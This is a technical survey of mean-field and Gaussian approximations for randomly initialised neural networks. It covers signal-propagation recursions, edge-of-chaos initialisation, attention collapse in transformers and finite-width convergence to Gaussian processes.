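# Mean-field and Gaussian-input approximations for randomly initialised deep networks

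## Random networks, Gaussian inputs and the two kinds of average

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units called neurons. Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers that connect the neurons. Before training, a computer draws each weight at random from a bell curve. The network computes nothing useful in this state, but we can work out a good deal about it without running it. The usual method treats the signals inside the network as Gaussian (bell-curved, in one dimension or many) and tracks only a few numbers per layer, such as how large the signals are and how strongly they vary together.

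Such approximations help engineers choose an initialisation from which a deep network will train, and help theorists predict how a model's error falls as it gets more data. They can also give estimates of a network's average output, or of how often it produces some rare output, without running it on sampled inputs.

### The network and its weights

Take an input vector x with d coordinates; d is the input dimension. A fully connected network passes x through L hidden layers (L is the depth) of n neurons each (n is the width). Layer l computes

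zˡ = Wˡ yˡ⁻¹ + bˡ,  yˡ = φ(zˡ),  starting from y⁰ = x.

Here Wˡ is a matrix of weights and bˡ is a vector of added constants, the biases. The entries of zˡ are the pre-activations, the weighted sums that the neurons receive. The activation function φ acts on each entry separately. One more matrix, the linear readout, follows the last hidden layer and has no activation function after it. The examples use two choices of φ. ReLU is max(0, z), and tanh is an S-shaped curve that maps every number to a value between −1 and 1.

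Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, draw every weight independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ_w²/n, and every bias from one with variance σ_b². In the first layer, the divisor is d, the number of incoming connections. Dividing by n keeps the variance of a pre-activation from growing with the width. Each of the n terms w_j y_j in the sum contributes variance (σ_w²/n) y_j², so the pre-activation has variance σ_w² times the average of y_j², plus σ_b². If the weight variance were 1 instead, a layer of 1,000 neurons would give the next layer pre-activations about thirty times as large, and nearly every tanh neuron would output a value close to −1 or 1. For ReLU, the common choice is σ_w² = 2 with no biases, which the survey *Optimization for deep learning* (2019) lists as Kaiming initialisation.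 The 2 compensates for the ReLU, which removes half the mean square of any signal symmetric about zero.

### Means, covariances and cumulants

Let z be a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1) and y = ReLU(z). The mean, or average value, of y is 1/√(2π), about 0.40. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph have positive covariance because they tend to be bright together. A quantity's covariance with itself is its variance, which is about 0.34 for y. Dividing a covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

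A multivariate Gaussian is the bell curve in several dimensions, and its mean vector and covariance matrix determine it completely. In two dimensions that takes five numbers: two means, two variances and one covariance. If x is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and W is a matrix, then Wx is Gaussian with mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. Applying an activation function does not keep the distribution Gaussian. For example, y above equals zero half the time, which is impossible for a Gaussian with positive variance.

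Cumulants measure the departure. The cumulant of order k is what remains of the average product of k quantities after subtracting everything that the lower orders already account for. Formally, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, define cumulants by a recursion: the average of a product equals a sum over all ways of splitting its factors into groups, where each split contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. For two factors this reads

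E(z₁z₂) = κ(z₁)κ(z₂) + κ(z₁, z₂),

where E is the average and κ the cumulant. So order 1 is the mean and order 2 the covariance. For a quantity symmetric about zero, order 4 is E(z⁴) − 3E(z²)². A zero-mean Gaussian of variance K has E(z⁴) = 3K², so this cumulant vanishes, and Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, show by induction that all the higher ones vanish too. The ReLU output y, by contrast, has a third cumulant of about 0.33.

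The central limit theorem restores the Gaussian, because a sum of many independent terms, none of which dominates, is close to Gaussian. For example, the sum of n independent fair coin tosses worth +1 or −1, divided by √n, has variance 1 and fourth cumulant −2/n, which is −0.02 for a hundred coins. Cumulants of independent quantities add, so summing n such terms multiplies the order-k cumulant by n, and dividing the sum by √n multiplies it by n^(−k/2). The combined factor, n^(1−k/2), is constant for k = 2 and shrinks with n for every higher order. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) gives the same rate for the pre-activations of a layer with independent random weights.

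### Redrawing the weights or redrawing the input

A small example is a network with two input coordinates, one hidden layer of two ReLU neurons, one output and no biases. Kaiming initialisation gives a weight variance of 2/2 = 1, so all six weights are standard Gaussians.

When the input is fixed at x = (1, 1) and the weights are redrawn many times, each hidden pre-activation is the sum of two standard Gaussians, so it is exactly Gaussian with variance 2. The two neurons are independent because they share no weights. The output averages zero, since the readout weights are as often negative as positive, and its variance is again 2, so the signal has neither shrunk nor grown. The output is far from Gaussian, though. In a quarter of the draws both neurons are off and the output is exactly zero, and its fourth cumulant is 7.5 times its squared variance. With n hidden neurons instead of two, that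 ratio is 15/n, or 0.015 at width 1,000, because the output approaches a Gaussian as the width grows, by the central limit theorem.

We can instead fix one draw of the weights and average over random inputs. Suppose the hidden neurons have weights (0.6, 0.8) and (−1.2, 0.5), the readout weights are 1 and −0.5, and both input coordinates are standard Gaussian. The hidden pre-activations are then Gaussian with standard deviations 1 and 1.3, the ReLU outputs average 0.40 and 0.52, and the network's average output is 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14. The two neurons are no longer independent because they receive the same two random coordinates, and their pre-activations have a correlation of about −0.25. Another draw of the weights would give another average output, typically of size 0.8 and of either sign. The mean of these averages over all weight draws is zero, so it does not give the 0.14 for this particular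 network.

The average over weights suits the question of whether an initialisation is trainable, because a designer picks the variances σ_w² and σ_b² and leaves the individual weights to chance. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, used this average to compute the depth at which two different inputs become indistinguishable, and found that networks train when they are not much deeper than that. *DP-KFC* (2026), which presents a method for training on private data, uses the same kind of average to argue that the overall scale of a correction to the gradients depends on the architecture and not on the data.

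Finding a given network's average output requires the average over inputs. The algorithms of Wu and colleagues use one network's weights to estimate its mean output over Gaussian inputs, without running any input through it. This approach is most appealing for rare outputs. If an event has a probability below 1/N, estimating that probability from N random samples is worse than guessing zero.

Fischer and colleagues use an example to show how much the choice of average matters. In the infinite-width theory of fully connected networks, a set of images affects the result only through the scalar products between pairs of images. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves these products unchanged, so the average over weights does not change either. But the arrangement of pixels within an image carries information, and a particular network will generally respond differently to the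 shuffled set.

People confuse the two kinds of average partly because some quantities in a wide network come out nearly the same in every draw of the weights. Poole and colleagues tracked the mean square of a layer's pre-activations for a single input, and their theory matched simulations of individual tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer. Physicists call such quantities self-averaging, and their average over weights does describe a single network. The network's mean output over random inputs is not self-averaging. In the small example, its typical size stays at 0.8 however many hidden neurons one adds.

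The physicists' terms "quenched" and "annealed" do not reliably distinguish the two averages either, so the plain names "average over inputs" and "average over weights" are safer. Wu and colleagues call the average over inputs "quenched", because the weights stay frozen, and the average over weights "annealed". But Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe the infinite-width random network as a system with quenched disorder, also because its weights are frozen once drawn, even though the covariance they compute for it is an average over weights.

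### Where the Gaussian goes

One approach is to assume Gaussian inputs. Wu and colleagues assume that the input coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, which makes the first layer's pre-activations exactly Gaussian for any fixed weights. Real images are not Gaussian, so replacing their distribution with a Gaussian one needs justification.

The pre-activations of a hidden layer can also be approximated as Gaussian, but the justification depends on whether the average is over weights or inputs. For the average over weights, Huang and Deng apply the central limit theorem one layer after another. This argument becomes exact as the width goes to infinity, and it leads to the mean-field recursion, a set of layer-by-layer equations for the variance and correlation of signals. For the average over inputs, the corresponding method is covariance propagation, which passes a mean vector and a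 covariance matrix through one given network as if each layer's pre-activations were jointly Gaussian.

Width alone does not make that second assumption true. A ReLU network with one input coordinate, one hidden layer and no biases is a counterexample. For fixed weights, its output is a bent line, with one slope for positive x and another for negative x. Over random Gaussian x, the output therefore follows two half bell curves of different widths, however many hidden neurons the network has. If the hidden layer is wide, the output at a fixed x is still very nearly Gaussian over random weights.

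In a random features model, the hidden layers keep their random weights and only the final linear layer is trained. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an approximation that replaces the features and the signal behind the labels with one Gaussian vector that has the same mean and covariance. This replacement is expected to give the same training and test error, but the paper shows that this Gaussian equivalence can fail. Because the equivalence concerns errors after training, the individual features need not look Gaussian. ReLU features do not, since half of them are zero on a typical input. The trained predictor, which is a weighted sum of many features, does have to be close to Gaussian.

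### What "mean field" refers to

In the literature on random networks, "mean field" usually means the infinite-width recursion. Schoenholz and colleagues define the approximation as replacing each pre-activation with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) gives "signal propagation" as another name for this analysis and criticises it for leaving the interpretation of its expectations unclear. The criticism seems fair, since the two kinds of average are easily confused.

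The older use of "mean-field" comes from the physics of magnets. *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* (Gabrié, 2019) traces it to Curie and Weiss. Each atom in a magnet is subject to a fluctuating field from the others, and the approximation keeps only the mean of that field. It replaces a joint distribution with a product of separate ones, which removes every correlation, so the average of a product becomes the product of the averages. In a network, this means treating the neurons in a layer as independent.

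The two uses agree in one case, when the input is fixed, the average is over weights and the width is infinite. Neurons in the same layer are then independent, so neglecting their correlations introduces no error. For fixed weights and random inputs, neglecting them is an approximation. It would drop the −0.25 in the small network above and, in a wide random network, covariances that Wu and colleagues put at around 1/√n for a typical pair of neurons.

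The mean-field limit of training is a different theory, about networks whose weights are changing. Huang and Deng explain that it arises when the readout of a network with one hidden layer carries a factor 1/n, instead of the 1/√n of the Gaussian theory, and the learning rate is rescaled to match. The weights of individual neurons then move far from their initial values, and the hidden layer learns features of the data. In *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019) describe this process by a differential equation for the probability distribution of the neurons' weights, which need not be Gaussian. They prove that the description holds once the number of neurons exceeds a bound that does not depend on the dimension.

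## How the size and similarity of signals change from layer to layer

The variance q of the pre-activations in a wide random network measures the size of the signal in each layer. When two inputs pass through the same network, the correlation c between their pre-activations measures how similar the two signals are. Both q and c are averages over weights, with the inputs held fixed. Poole and colleagues derived a recursion for each quantity, and Schoenholz and colleagues used the recursions to predict how deep a network can be before training fails.

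### The variance of one signal

With layer l−1 fixed and new weights and biases drawn for layer l, each pre-activation in layer l is Gaussian, and its variance is again σ_w² times the average of φ(z)² over the n neurons of layer l−1, plus σ_b². If those n neurons are themselves independent Gaussians with variance qˡ⁻¹, and n is large, the average is close to its expected value. This gives the variance recursion

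qˡ = σ_w² E[φ(√(qˡ⁻¹) Z)²] + σ_b²,

where Z is a standard Gaussian. The first layer has q¹ = σ_w²|x|²/d + σ_b², where |x|² is the squared length of the input.

In a tanh network with σ_w² = 1.76 and σ_b² = 0.05, a signal that starts at q = 1 shrinks to 0.74, 0.65 and 0.61 over the next three layers and settles at 0.57. A signal that starts below 0.57 grows to the same value. Poole and colleagues found that q often reaches its fixed point, q*, within about four layers, so a tanh network soon loses information about the input vector's length.

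ReLU behaves differently because it has no natural scale. It halves the mean square of its input, so the recursion is qˡ = (σ_w²/2) qˡ⁻¹ + σ_b². Without biases, Kaiming initialisation (σ_w² = 2) preserves q exactly. With σ_w² = 1, q halves in every layer and falls to about a millionth of its initial value after twenty layers. With σ_w² = 3, it grows more than three-thousandfold over the same depth.

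### The correlation of two signals

The same argument works for two inputs. Their pre-activations at one neuron are jointly Gaussian because they share the same weights. Once both variances have settled at q*, the correlation changes from layer to layer by the correlation map

c → (σ_w² E[φ(u₁) φ(u₂)] + σ_b²) / q*,

where u₁ and u₂ are Gaussians with variance q* and correlation c.

The point c = 1 is always a fixed point of this map, since two identical inputs stay identical. What matters is whether two nearly identical inputs move together or apart. If their pre-activations differ by a small amount δ, the activation function turns the difference into about φ′(z)δ, where φ′ is the slope of φ. The next weight matrix then multiplies the mean square by σ_w². So each layer multiplies the squared distance between the signals, and with it 1 − c, by

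χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* Z)²].

This is also the slope of the correlation map at c = 1.

The recursions also show why shuffling the pixels of every image made no difference to the average over weights. They depend on the data only through their starting values: the squared length |x|² of each input and the overlap (scalar product) x·x′ of each pair. For 1,000 colour images of 3,072 numbers each, there are 500,500 starting values. This result holds for a given list of inputs and does not by itself justify replacing their distribution with a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance.

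### Order, chaos and depth scales

If χ₁ is below 1, the fixed point at c = 1 is stable and the signals of any two inputs converge. Poole and colleagues call this the ordered phase. If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where nearby inputs separate and c moves to a lower fixed point c*. Critical initialisation is the boundary χ₁ = 1, often called the "edge of chaos".

In both phases the correlation ends up at a value that does not depend on how similar the inputs were. Schoenholz and colleagues expanded the recursions around their fixed points and found that the remaining gap shrinks exponentially, as e^(−l/ξ). The length ξ is a depth scale, the number of layers over which the gap falls by a factor of about 2.7. For the correlation it is

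ξ_c = −1 / ln(σ_w² E[φ′(u₁) φ′(u₂)]),

with u₁ and u₂ at the fixed-point correlation. In the ordered phase this is simply −1/ln χ₁. It goes to infinity as χ₁ approaches 1. The depth scale for q stays finite there, at least for tanh, which is why a critical network can keep information about the angle between two inputs long after it has lost their lengths.

Solving the recursions numerically for tanh with σ_b² = 0.05 gives the following.

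| Weight variance σ_w² | Settled variance q* | χ₁ | Settled correlation c* | Depth scale ξ_c (layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 1.50 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 1 | 16 |
| 1.76 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1 | infinite |
| 2.50 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 0.44 | about 11 |

Some activation functions have no critical point. *A Mean Field Theory of Quantized Deep Networks* (Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry, 2019) studies activation functions that take only a few values, as in networks built for small devices. If a neuron outputs only the sign of its input, the depth scale is less than three layers whatever the variances. With N evenly spaced output levels, the largest achievable depth scale is roughly ½(N + 1)^1.82, or about 87 layers for N = 16.

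Losing the correlation is usually thought to hurt learning because, if all pairs of inputs end up equally similar, the output no longer distinguishes one class from another. A network might still learn its training examples, since deep networks can fit random labels. Blumenfeld and colleagues argue that the damage then shows up on new examples, because early in training the error at a typical test point should not fall. They add that the infinite-width predictions hold well once layers have a few hundred neurons.

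### ReLU compared with a critical tanh network

For ReLU with weight variance 2/n and no biases, the correlation map has a closed form. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, derive it from its slope. The slope at c is twice the probability that two standard Gaussians with correlation c are both positive, which is 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π. Integrating, with the condition that 1 maps to 1, gives

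c → [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π.

One application of the map raises the correlation between two inputs from c = 0 to 1/π, or about 0.318. The mean of a ReLU output is 1/√(2π), so the average product of two independent outputs is 1/(2π), and multiplying by the weight variance doubles this to 1/π. The next three applications give 0.494, 0.605 and 0.681. The correlation is 0.87 after ten applications, 0.95 after twenty and 0.99 after fifty, when two inputs that began at right angles are about nine degrees apart.

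The slope of the map at c = 1 is 1, so this network is critical, but its correlations still converge to 1, more slowly than exponentially. Hayou and colleagues show that 1 − c eventually falls as 9π²/(2l²). Changing σ_w² does not prevent this convergence, because without biases σ_w² cancels out of the correlation. A ReLU network therefore has no chaotic phase in which the angles between signals grow. Schoenholz and colleagues had left ReLU out of their theory because its variance need not converge, so Hayou and colleagues call (σ_w², σ_b²) = (2, 0) a "weak" edge of chaos.

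A smooth activation function such as tanh keeps inputs apart for longer. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, writes ε for 1 − c and gives the law on the critical line as

ε_l = ε₀ / (1 + κ ε₀ l),  with κ = ½ σ_w² q* E[φ″(√q* Z)²],

where φ″ is the second derivative of φ. This falls as 1/l instead of 1/l². For the critical tanh network in the table, κ is about 0.16. Two inputs that start with c = 0.9 reach about 0.945 after fifty layers, so ε has roughly halved. In the ReLU network the same pair reaches 0.992, and ε has shrunk twelvefold.

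The difference comes from the kink in ReLU. When two signals are close, the fraction of neurons active for only one of them is proportional to √ε, and each such neuron contributes an error of order ε. The map therefore brings the signals closer by an amount of order ε^(3/2), which is much larger than the order ε² change for a smooth function when ε is small.

Tanh's critical initialisations form a line, so users can also choose among them. The line starts at σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0, where q* is zero and the network is effectively linear. A linear network preserves every correlation but can compute only linear functions. Moving up the line makes the network more nonlinear and speeds up the drift towards c = 1. Hayou and colleagues suggest choosing the point where κ times the depth is about 1. Caesar measured how much information about the similarity of two inputs survived in simulated networks,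 and found that it began to fall when κ times the depth reached about 2. The two values differ by a factor of two, which is close for a rule of thumb.

### Gradients

Training adjusts each weight using the gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes with that weight. Backpropagation computes the gradients from the last layer down. If δᵢˡ is the derivative of the error with respect to pre-activation i in layer l, then

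δᵢˡ = φ′(zᵢˡ) Σⱼ δⱼˡ⁺¹ Wⱼᵢˡ⁺¹.

Schoenholz and colleagues squared this, averaged over the weights, and found that in a network of constant width, the mean squared gradient in layer l is χ₁ times that in layer l+1. So χ₁ determines both whether nearby inputs converge and whether gradients vanish or explode. Going back through a hundred layers multiplies the mean squared gradient by about 10⁻¹², 0.002, 1 and 260,000 for the four rows of the table, respectively.

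The two factors in the backward sum, Wˡ⁺¹ and δˡ⁺¹, are not independent, because Wˡ⁺¹ also helped to produce the pre-activations of layer l+1, on which δˡ⁺¹ depends. For the derivation, Schoenholz and colleagues made the extra assumption that they are independent, as though the backward pass used a fresh draw of the weights. They then checked the prediction on random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons, using MNIST images of handwritten digits. The gradients grew or shrank exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rates.

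*Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) describes this "gradient independence" approximation as omnipresent in earlier mean-field work. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) proves that the assumption gives the right answer at infinite width for standard architectures, provided that the output weights have mean zero, the activation functions are well-behaved, and the forward pass does not use a weight matrix together with its transpose. *Tensor Programs III* (Yang, 2020) gives a second justification by proving that the pre-activations of a random network become independent of its weights as the width grows, in the sense that random matrix theory calls asymptotic freeness.

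Caesar obtains a related result that holds at any width. If the gradient at the output points in a random direction, its squared length changes on the way backward through the network by a factor with the same probability distribution as the factor by which a small squared distance between two signals changes on the way forward. This is because a random Gaussian matrix and its transpose stretch random vectors by the same factors.

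### Training experiments

Schoenholz and colleagues tested whether the depth scale ξ_c predicts which networks can learn. They trained tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers and σ_w² from 1 to 4, holding σ_b² at 0.05, on MNIST and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They used two optimisers and several training times, from 200 to 14,000 steps. Networks learned when their depth was below about 6ξ_c, and this limit did not obviously depend on the data set, the optimiser or the training time. The limit would be around 22 layers for the first row of the table and 94 for the second. Schoenholz and colleagues found the factor of 6 experimentally and had no explanation for it.

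They also used dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, to separate the effect of signal similarity from that of vanishing or exploding gradients. With dropout, two copies of the same input no longer stay identical, so c = 1 stops being a fixed point and ξ_c is always finite, but the size of the gradients can still be stable. Dropping just 1% of neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, roughly as ξ_c predicted. Very deep networks should still have trained if vanishing or exploding gradients were the only obstacle, so this is good evidence that the similarity of signals matters in its own right.

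Hayou and colleagues trained networks with 200 layers of 300 neurons each. On MNIST, critical tanh and ReLU networks reached 97.2% and 93.6% accuracy after 100 passes through the data, while networks started in the ordered phase stayed at about 10%, no better than guessing. Critical initialisation therefore made these networks trainable, but they still classified CIFAR-10 images poorly, with accuracies of 44% for tanh and 37% for ReLU.

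Later results are consistent with this, and they show how much the details of a critical initialisation matter. Caesar trained tanh networks with 64 neurons per layer on MNIST for two passes, using a hundred networks for each initialisation:

| Initialisation | Accuracy, 32 layers | Accuracy, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| σ_w² = 1/3 (default in the PyTorch library) | 11% | 11% |
| σ_w² = 1, no biases | 94% | 71% |
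| σ_w² = 2 | 94% | 57% |
| Critical line, position chosen for the depth | 95% | 89% |

The first row's failure is predictable because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so χ₁ is at most 1/3 and the depth scale is less than one layer. The second row is the end of the critical line. It should do well according to the infinite-width theory, but in networks this narrow the typical signal decays with depth. The last row also benefits from a first layer scaled so that the signal starts at q*. Caesar attributes most of the gain to this scaling and to the position on the critical line.

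These tests all use plain fully connected networks. In practice, deep networks usually have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, and normalisation layers, which rescale the signals. Both change the recursion and make the exact choice of σ_w² much less important.

### When outputs become nearly independent

A correlation that tends to 1 is bad for training, while one that tends to 0 makes the network resemble a random function, with unrelated outputs for different inputs. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) study networks with no biases and inputs scaled so that q = 1. They set σ_w² = 1/E[φ(Z)²] after the first layer, which keeps q at 1. They prove that the correlation between any two inputs that are not multiples of each other decays exponentially to zero if and only if φ is nonlinear and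 E[φ(Z)] = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero correlation are independent, so the outputs are nearly independent at large width.

The proof uses a Hermite expansion, which writes φ as a sum of polynomials, a₀ + a₁z + a₂(z² − 1) + …, that are orthogonal under a Gaussian. The average product of two different polynomials is zero even when their arguments are correlated, and for two polynomials of the same order k it is k! cᵏ. The correlation map therefore becomes a power series:

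c → Σₖ aₖ² k! cᵏ / E[φ(Z)²].

The coefficients are all nonnegative and add up to 1, so the map is convex between 0 and 1. For a nonlinear φ, every starting correlation strictly between −1 and 1 converges to the same fixed point. This fixed point is 0 exactly when the constant term, E[φ(Z)]²/E[φ(Z)²], is 0. The constant term is 0 for tanh, by symmetry, and 0.318 for ReLU, which is the correlation that unrelated inputs reached after one application of the map.

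Subtracting the constant 1/√(2π), about 0.40, from every ReLU output makes its mean zero. If σ_w² is adjusted to keep q = 1, a correlation of 0.5 between two signals then falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 over the first three layers, and is below 0.05 after ten. With plain ReLU, the same correlation rises to 0.61 after one layer and continues towards 1.

This independence makes the networks harder to train, as the gradient recursion shows. When the constant term is zero, all the positive coefficients belong to powers of order one or higher, so the slope of the map at c = 1 is above 1 for any nonlinear φ, and the networks are in the chaotic phase. For the shifted ReLU the slope is 1.47, which multiplies the squared gradient by about 200 million over fifty layers. For tanh with this choice of weights the slope is 1.18. The critical tanh network avoids the chaotic phase by having biases, which add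 the same constant to both signals and keep them correlated.

Dunbar and Aaronson wanted random-looking networks for a question about interpretability. The Alignment Research Center has conjectured that when a random circuit has a property that would be a remarkable coincidence, there is a short explanation that a fast algorithm can check. The neural-network version concerns random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and a depth proportional to log n. The rare property is that no input made up of +1s and −1s gives an output whose coordinates are all negative. The checker must accept some explanation for every network with the property, and must reject all explanations for 99% of random networks. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. Their theorem relies on an expansion in 1/n, and making the dependence between outputs exponentially small in the depth may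 require a width that grows exponentially with the depth.

### What attention adds

A transformer, the architecture used in current language models, processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a vector. It alternates small fully connected networks, which act on each token separately, with attention layers, which mix the tokens. Because of this mixing, the recursion has to track the similarity between tokens in the same sequence. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) does this with two numbers, q and p. The first, q, is the average squared length of a token vector divided by its dimension, and p is the average dot product of two different token vectors, divided by the same dimension. The correlation between tokens is p/q.

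In an attention layer, every token computes a score for every other token from two random matrices, the query and key weights. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives attention weights that add up to 1. The layer's output for a token is the average of all the tokens with these weights, multiplied by a third random matrix whose entries have variance σ_v² divided by the dimension. Squaring that weighted average gives

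q → σ_v² [p + (q − p)Y],  p → σ_v² p,

where Y is the sum of the squared attention weights of one token. If attention is spread evenly over T tokens, Y is 1/T, which is close to zero for a long sequence. Then q and p become equal, so the correlation jumps to 1 in a single layer. The literature calls this rank collapse. If each token attends to a single other token, Y is 1 and the correlation does not change.

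The new difficulty is finding Y, because the weights involve exponentials of random scores and a few large scores can dominate the sum. Giorlandino and Goldt noticed that physicists had already solved the same problem for the random energy model, a model of disordered materials. If the scores have a standard deviation proportional to β√(ln T), infinitely long sequences have a sharp threshold at β_c = √(2/(q(q − p))), which is √2 for unrelated tokens with q = 1. Y is zero below this threshold and rises as 1 − β_c/β above it, as a few tokens come to receive most of the attention. In sequences of realistic length, the change is gradual and begins at around half the threshold.

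Large β keeps the tokens distinct but causes entropy collapse. The random initial weights determine which few tokens receive attention, whatever the text means, and training becomes unstable. Skip connections help with rank collapse but do not cure entropy collapse, so the workable choice is a small β with strong skip connections.

The required strength of the skip connections follows from the recursion. A skip connection of strength α adds α²q to the new q and α²p to the new p. With Y = 0, each attention layer multiplies the ratio c/(1 − c) by 1 + σ_v²/α². If α and σ_v are both 1, the ratio doubles at each layer, and tokens with a correlation of 0.1 reach 0.99 after ten layers. If α² is 60 and σ_v is still 1, the ratio grows by a factor of only 2.7 over sixty layers, and the same tokens end with a correlation near 0.23. The fully connected parts also increase c, through the ReLU map given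 earlier. Adding them and a normalisation step that resets q to 1 completes the recursion for a whole transformer block.

Giorlandino and Goldt tested this recursion on BERT, a transformer that reads whole passages at once, using a collection of simple children's stories. The predicted token similarity closely followed the measured similarity. They then trained 60-layer versions from two initialisations in each regime. Those that began in either kind of collapse failed to learn. The test was small, but the outcomes were clear.

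The theory fits less well for models that generate text, in which each token can attend only to earlier ones. The first few tokens have little to average over, so two numbers no longer describe the sequence. Giorlandino and Goldt treat their recursion as an approximation for tokens late in a long text.

*Homogenized Transformers* (Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet, 2026) takes a different limit, with many attention layers that each change the tokens only slightly. Earlier mathematical work had shown that tokens cluster when every layer uses the same weights, but this might have been an effect of applying one map repeatedly. Koubbi and colleagues drew new random weights for each layer and proved that the tokens then move randomly, driven by noise they all share. The tokens can still cluster, even when the average push from a single layer is zero, so clustering does not depend on repeated weights.

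In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for similar behaviour in real language model architectures. They took eight trained models, replaced the weights inside the blocks with random ones at various scales, and followed 96 long documents through the layers in 156 such runs. The tokens of a document mostly collapsed together when the weights were small, and different documents mostly became indistinguishable when the weights were large. The eight trained models stayed between these extremes from about a tenth of the way through their layers.

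## How wide a network must be for its depth

The recursions for variance and correlation are exact only at infinite width. In a finite network, the variance of a layer's pre-activations depends on the random weights in earlier layers, and the resulting deviations can build up with depth. A width that is ample for four layers can therefore be too small for a hundred. In plain ReLU networks, whether the width is sufficient depends on the depth-to-width ratio L/n.

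### Convergence to a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Radford Neal showed in 1996 that a random network with one hidden layer converges to a Gaussian process as its width grows. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) extended this to deep networks by sending the widths to infinity one layer at a time. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues let all the widths grow together in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

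*Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (Hanin, 2021) proves the result under weaker assumptions. The depth, input dimension and number of outputs stay fixed while the hidden widths go to infinity. The weights are independent draws from any single distribution with mean zero and finite moments, scaled to variance σ_w²/n. The biases are Gaussian, and the slope of the activation function grows no faster than a polynomial. Over any closed and bounded set of inputs, the network then converges to a Gaussian process with mean zero. Its outputs become independent, and the recursion gives the covariance between any two inputs.

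The weights need not be Gaussian. A network whose weights are each +σ_w/√n or −σ_w/√n with equal probability also has a Gaussian limit. Its first-layer pre-activations do not become Gaussian, because each sums only d terms, and this changes the starting values of the recursion. The biases must be Gaussian, because each neuron has only one bias rather than a sum of many that would approach a Gaussian.

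In *Tensor Programs I*, Yang (2019) proved a version of the theorem for networks with convolutions, attention, skip connections and normalisation layers.

The infinite-width limit can be used to make predictions without training a network. A Gaussian process has an exact formula for its conditional distribution at a new input, given labelled examples. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* applied this formula to MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the predictions were typically better than those of trained finite-width networks.

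### Where the finite-width error comes from

With Gaussian weights and the signals in layer l held fixed, the pre-activations in layer l+1 are exactly Gaussian at any width. Each has the variance from which the recursion was derived,

S = σ_b² + (σ_w²/n) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over the n neurons of layer l. The recursion replaces S with its expected value. At finite width S differs from one draw of the earlier weights to the next, and this is the only departure from the Gaussian limit. The neurons are not quite independent beyond the first layer, and most of the work in Hanin's proof goes into showing that their dependence is too weak to matter in the limit.

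A pre-activation therefore has the form √S·Z, where Z is a standard Gaussian independent of S. Since E(Z⁴) = 3, its fourth cumulant is

3E(S²) − 3E(S)² = 3 Var(S).

The random variance also makes the neurons in a layer dependent, because a draw with a large S tends to make them all large in magnitude. Hanin points out that two outputs of a network are independent only at infinite width, though Neal wrote that they are independent because they have separate weights.

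### Rates of convergence

We need a distance between probability distributions to say how close a finite network is to the limit. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The convex distance is the largest such difference over events of the form "the outputs lie in this convex region". The 2-Wasserstein distance is the root-mean-square gap between two random variables with the given distributions, paired to make that gap as small as possible.

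*Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) credits Basteri and Trevisan with the first quantitative proof. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, quotes their bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance, which has one term of order 1/√n for each hidden layer. Each later layer multiplies the terms from earlier layers by σ_w times the steepest slope of φ. For ReLU with Kaiming initialisation this factor is √2, so in a 32-layer network the first layer's term grows by a factor of about 46,000. The true error grows far more slowly than this upper bound.

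Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, proved matching upper and lower bounds of order 1/n on the total variation distance for a single input. S typically differs from its mean by an amount of order 1/√n, but draws with too much variance and draws with too little largely cancel in the average, leaving an error of order Var(S), which is of order 1/n.

For several inputs at once, Favaro and colleagues proved a rate of 1/√n in the convex distance and conjectured that the true rate was 1/n. Trevisan soon obtained 1/n in the 2-Wasserstein distance. Celli describes a later proof of 1/n in total variation, which settles the conjecture because the convex distance is never larger than total variation. Comparing whole functions is harder, and for ReLU and smooth activation functions Favaro and colleagues obtained a rate of only n^(−1/8). *Lifting Finite-Sample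 Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) is an attempt to find a general way to extend bounds from finite sets of inputs to whole functions.

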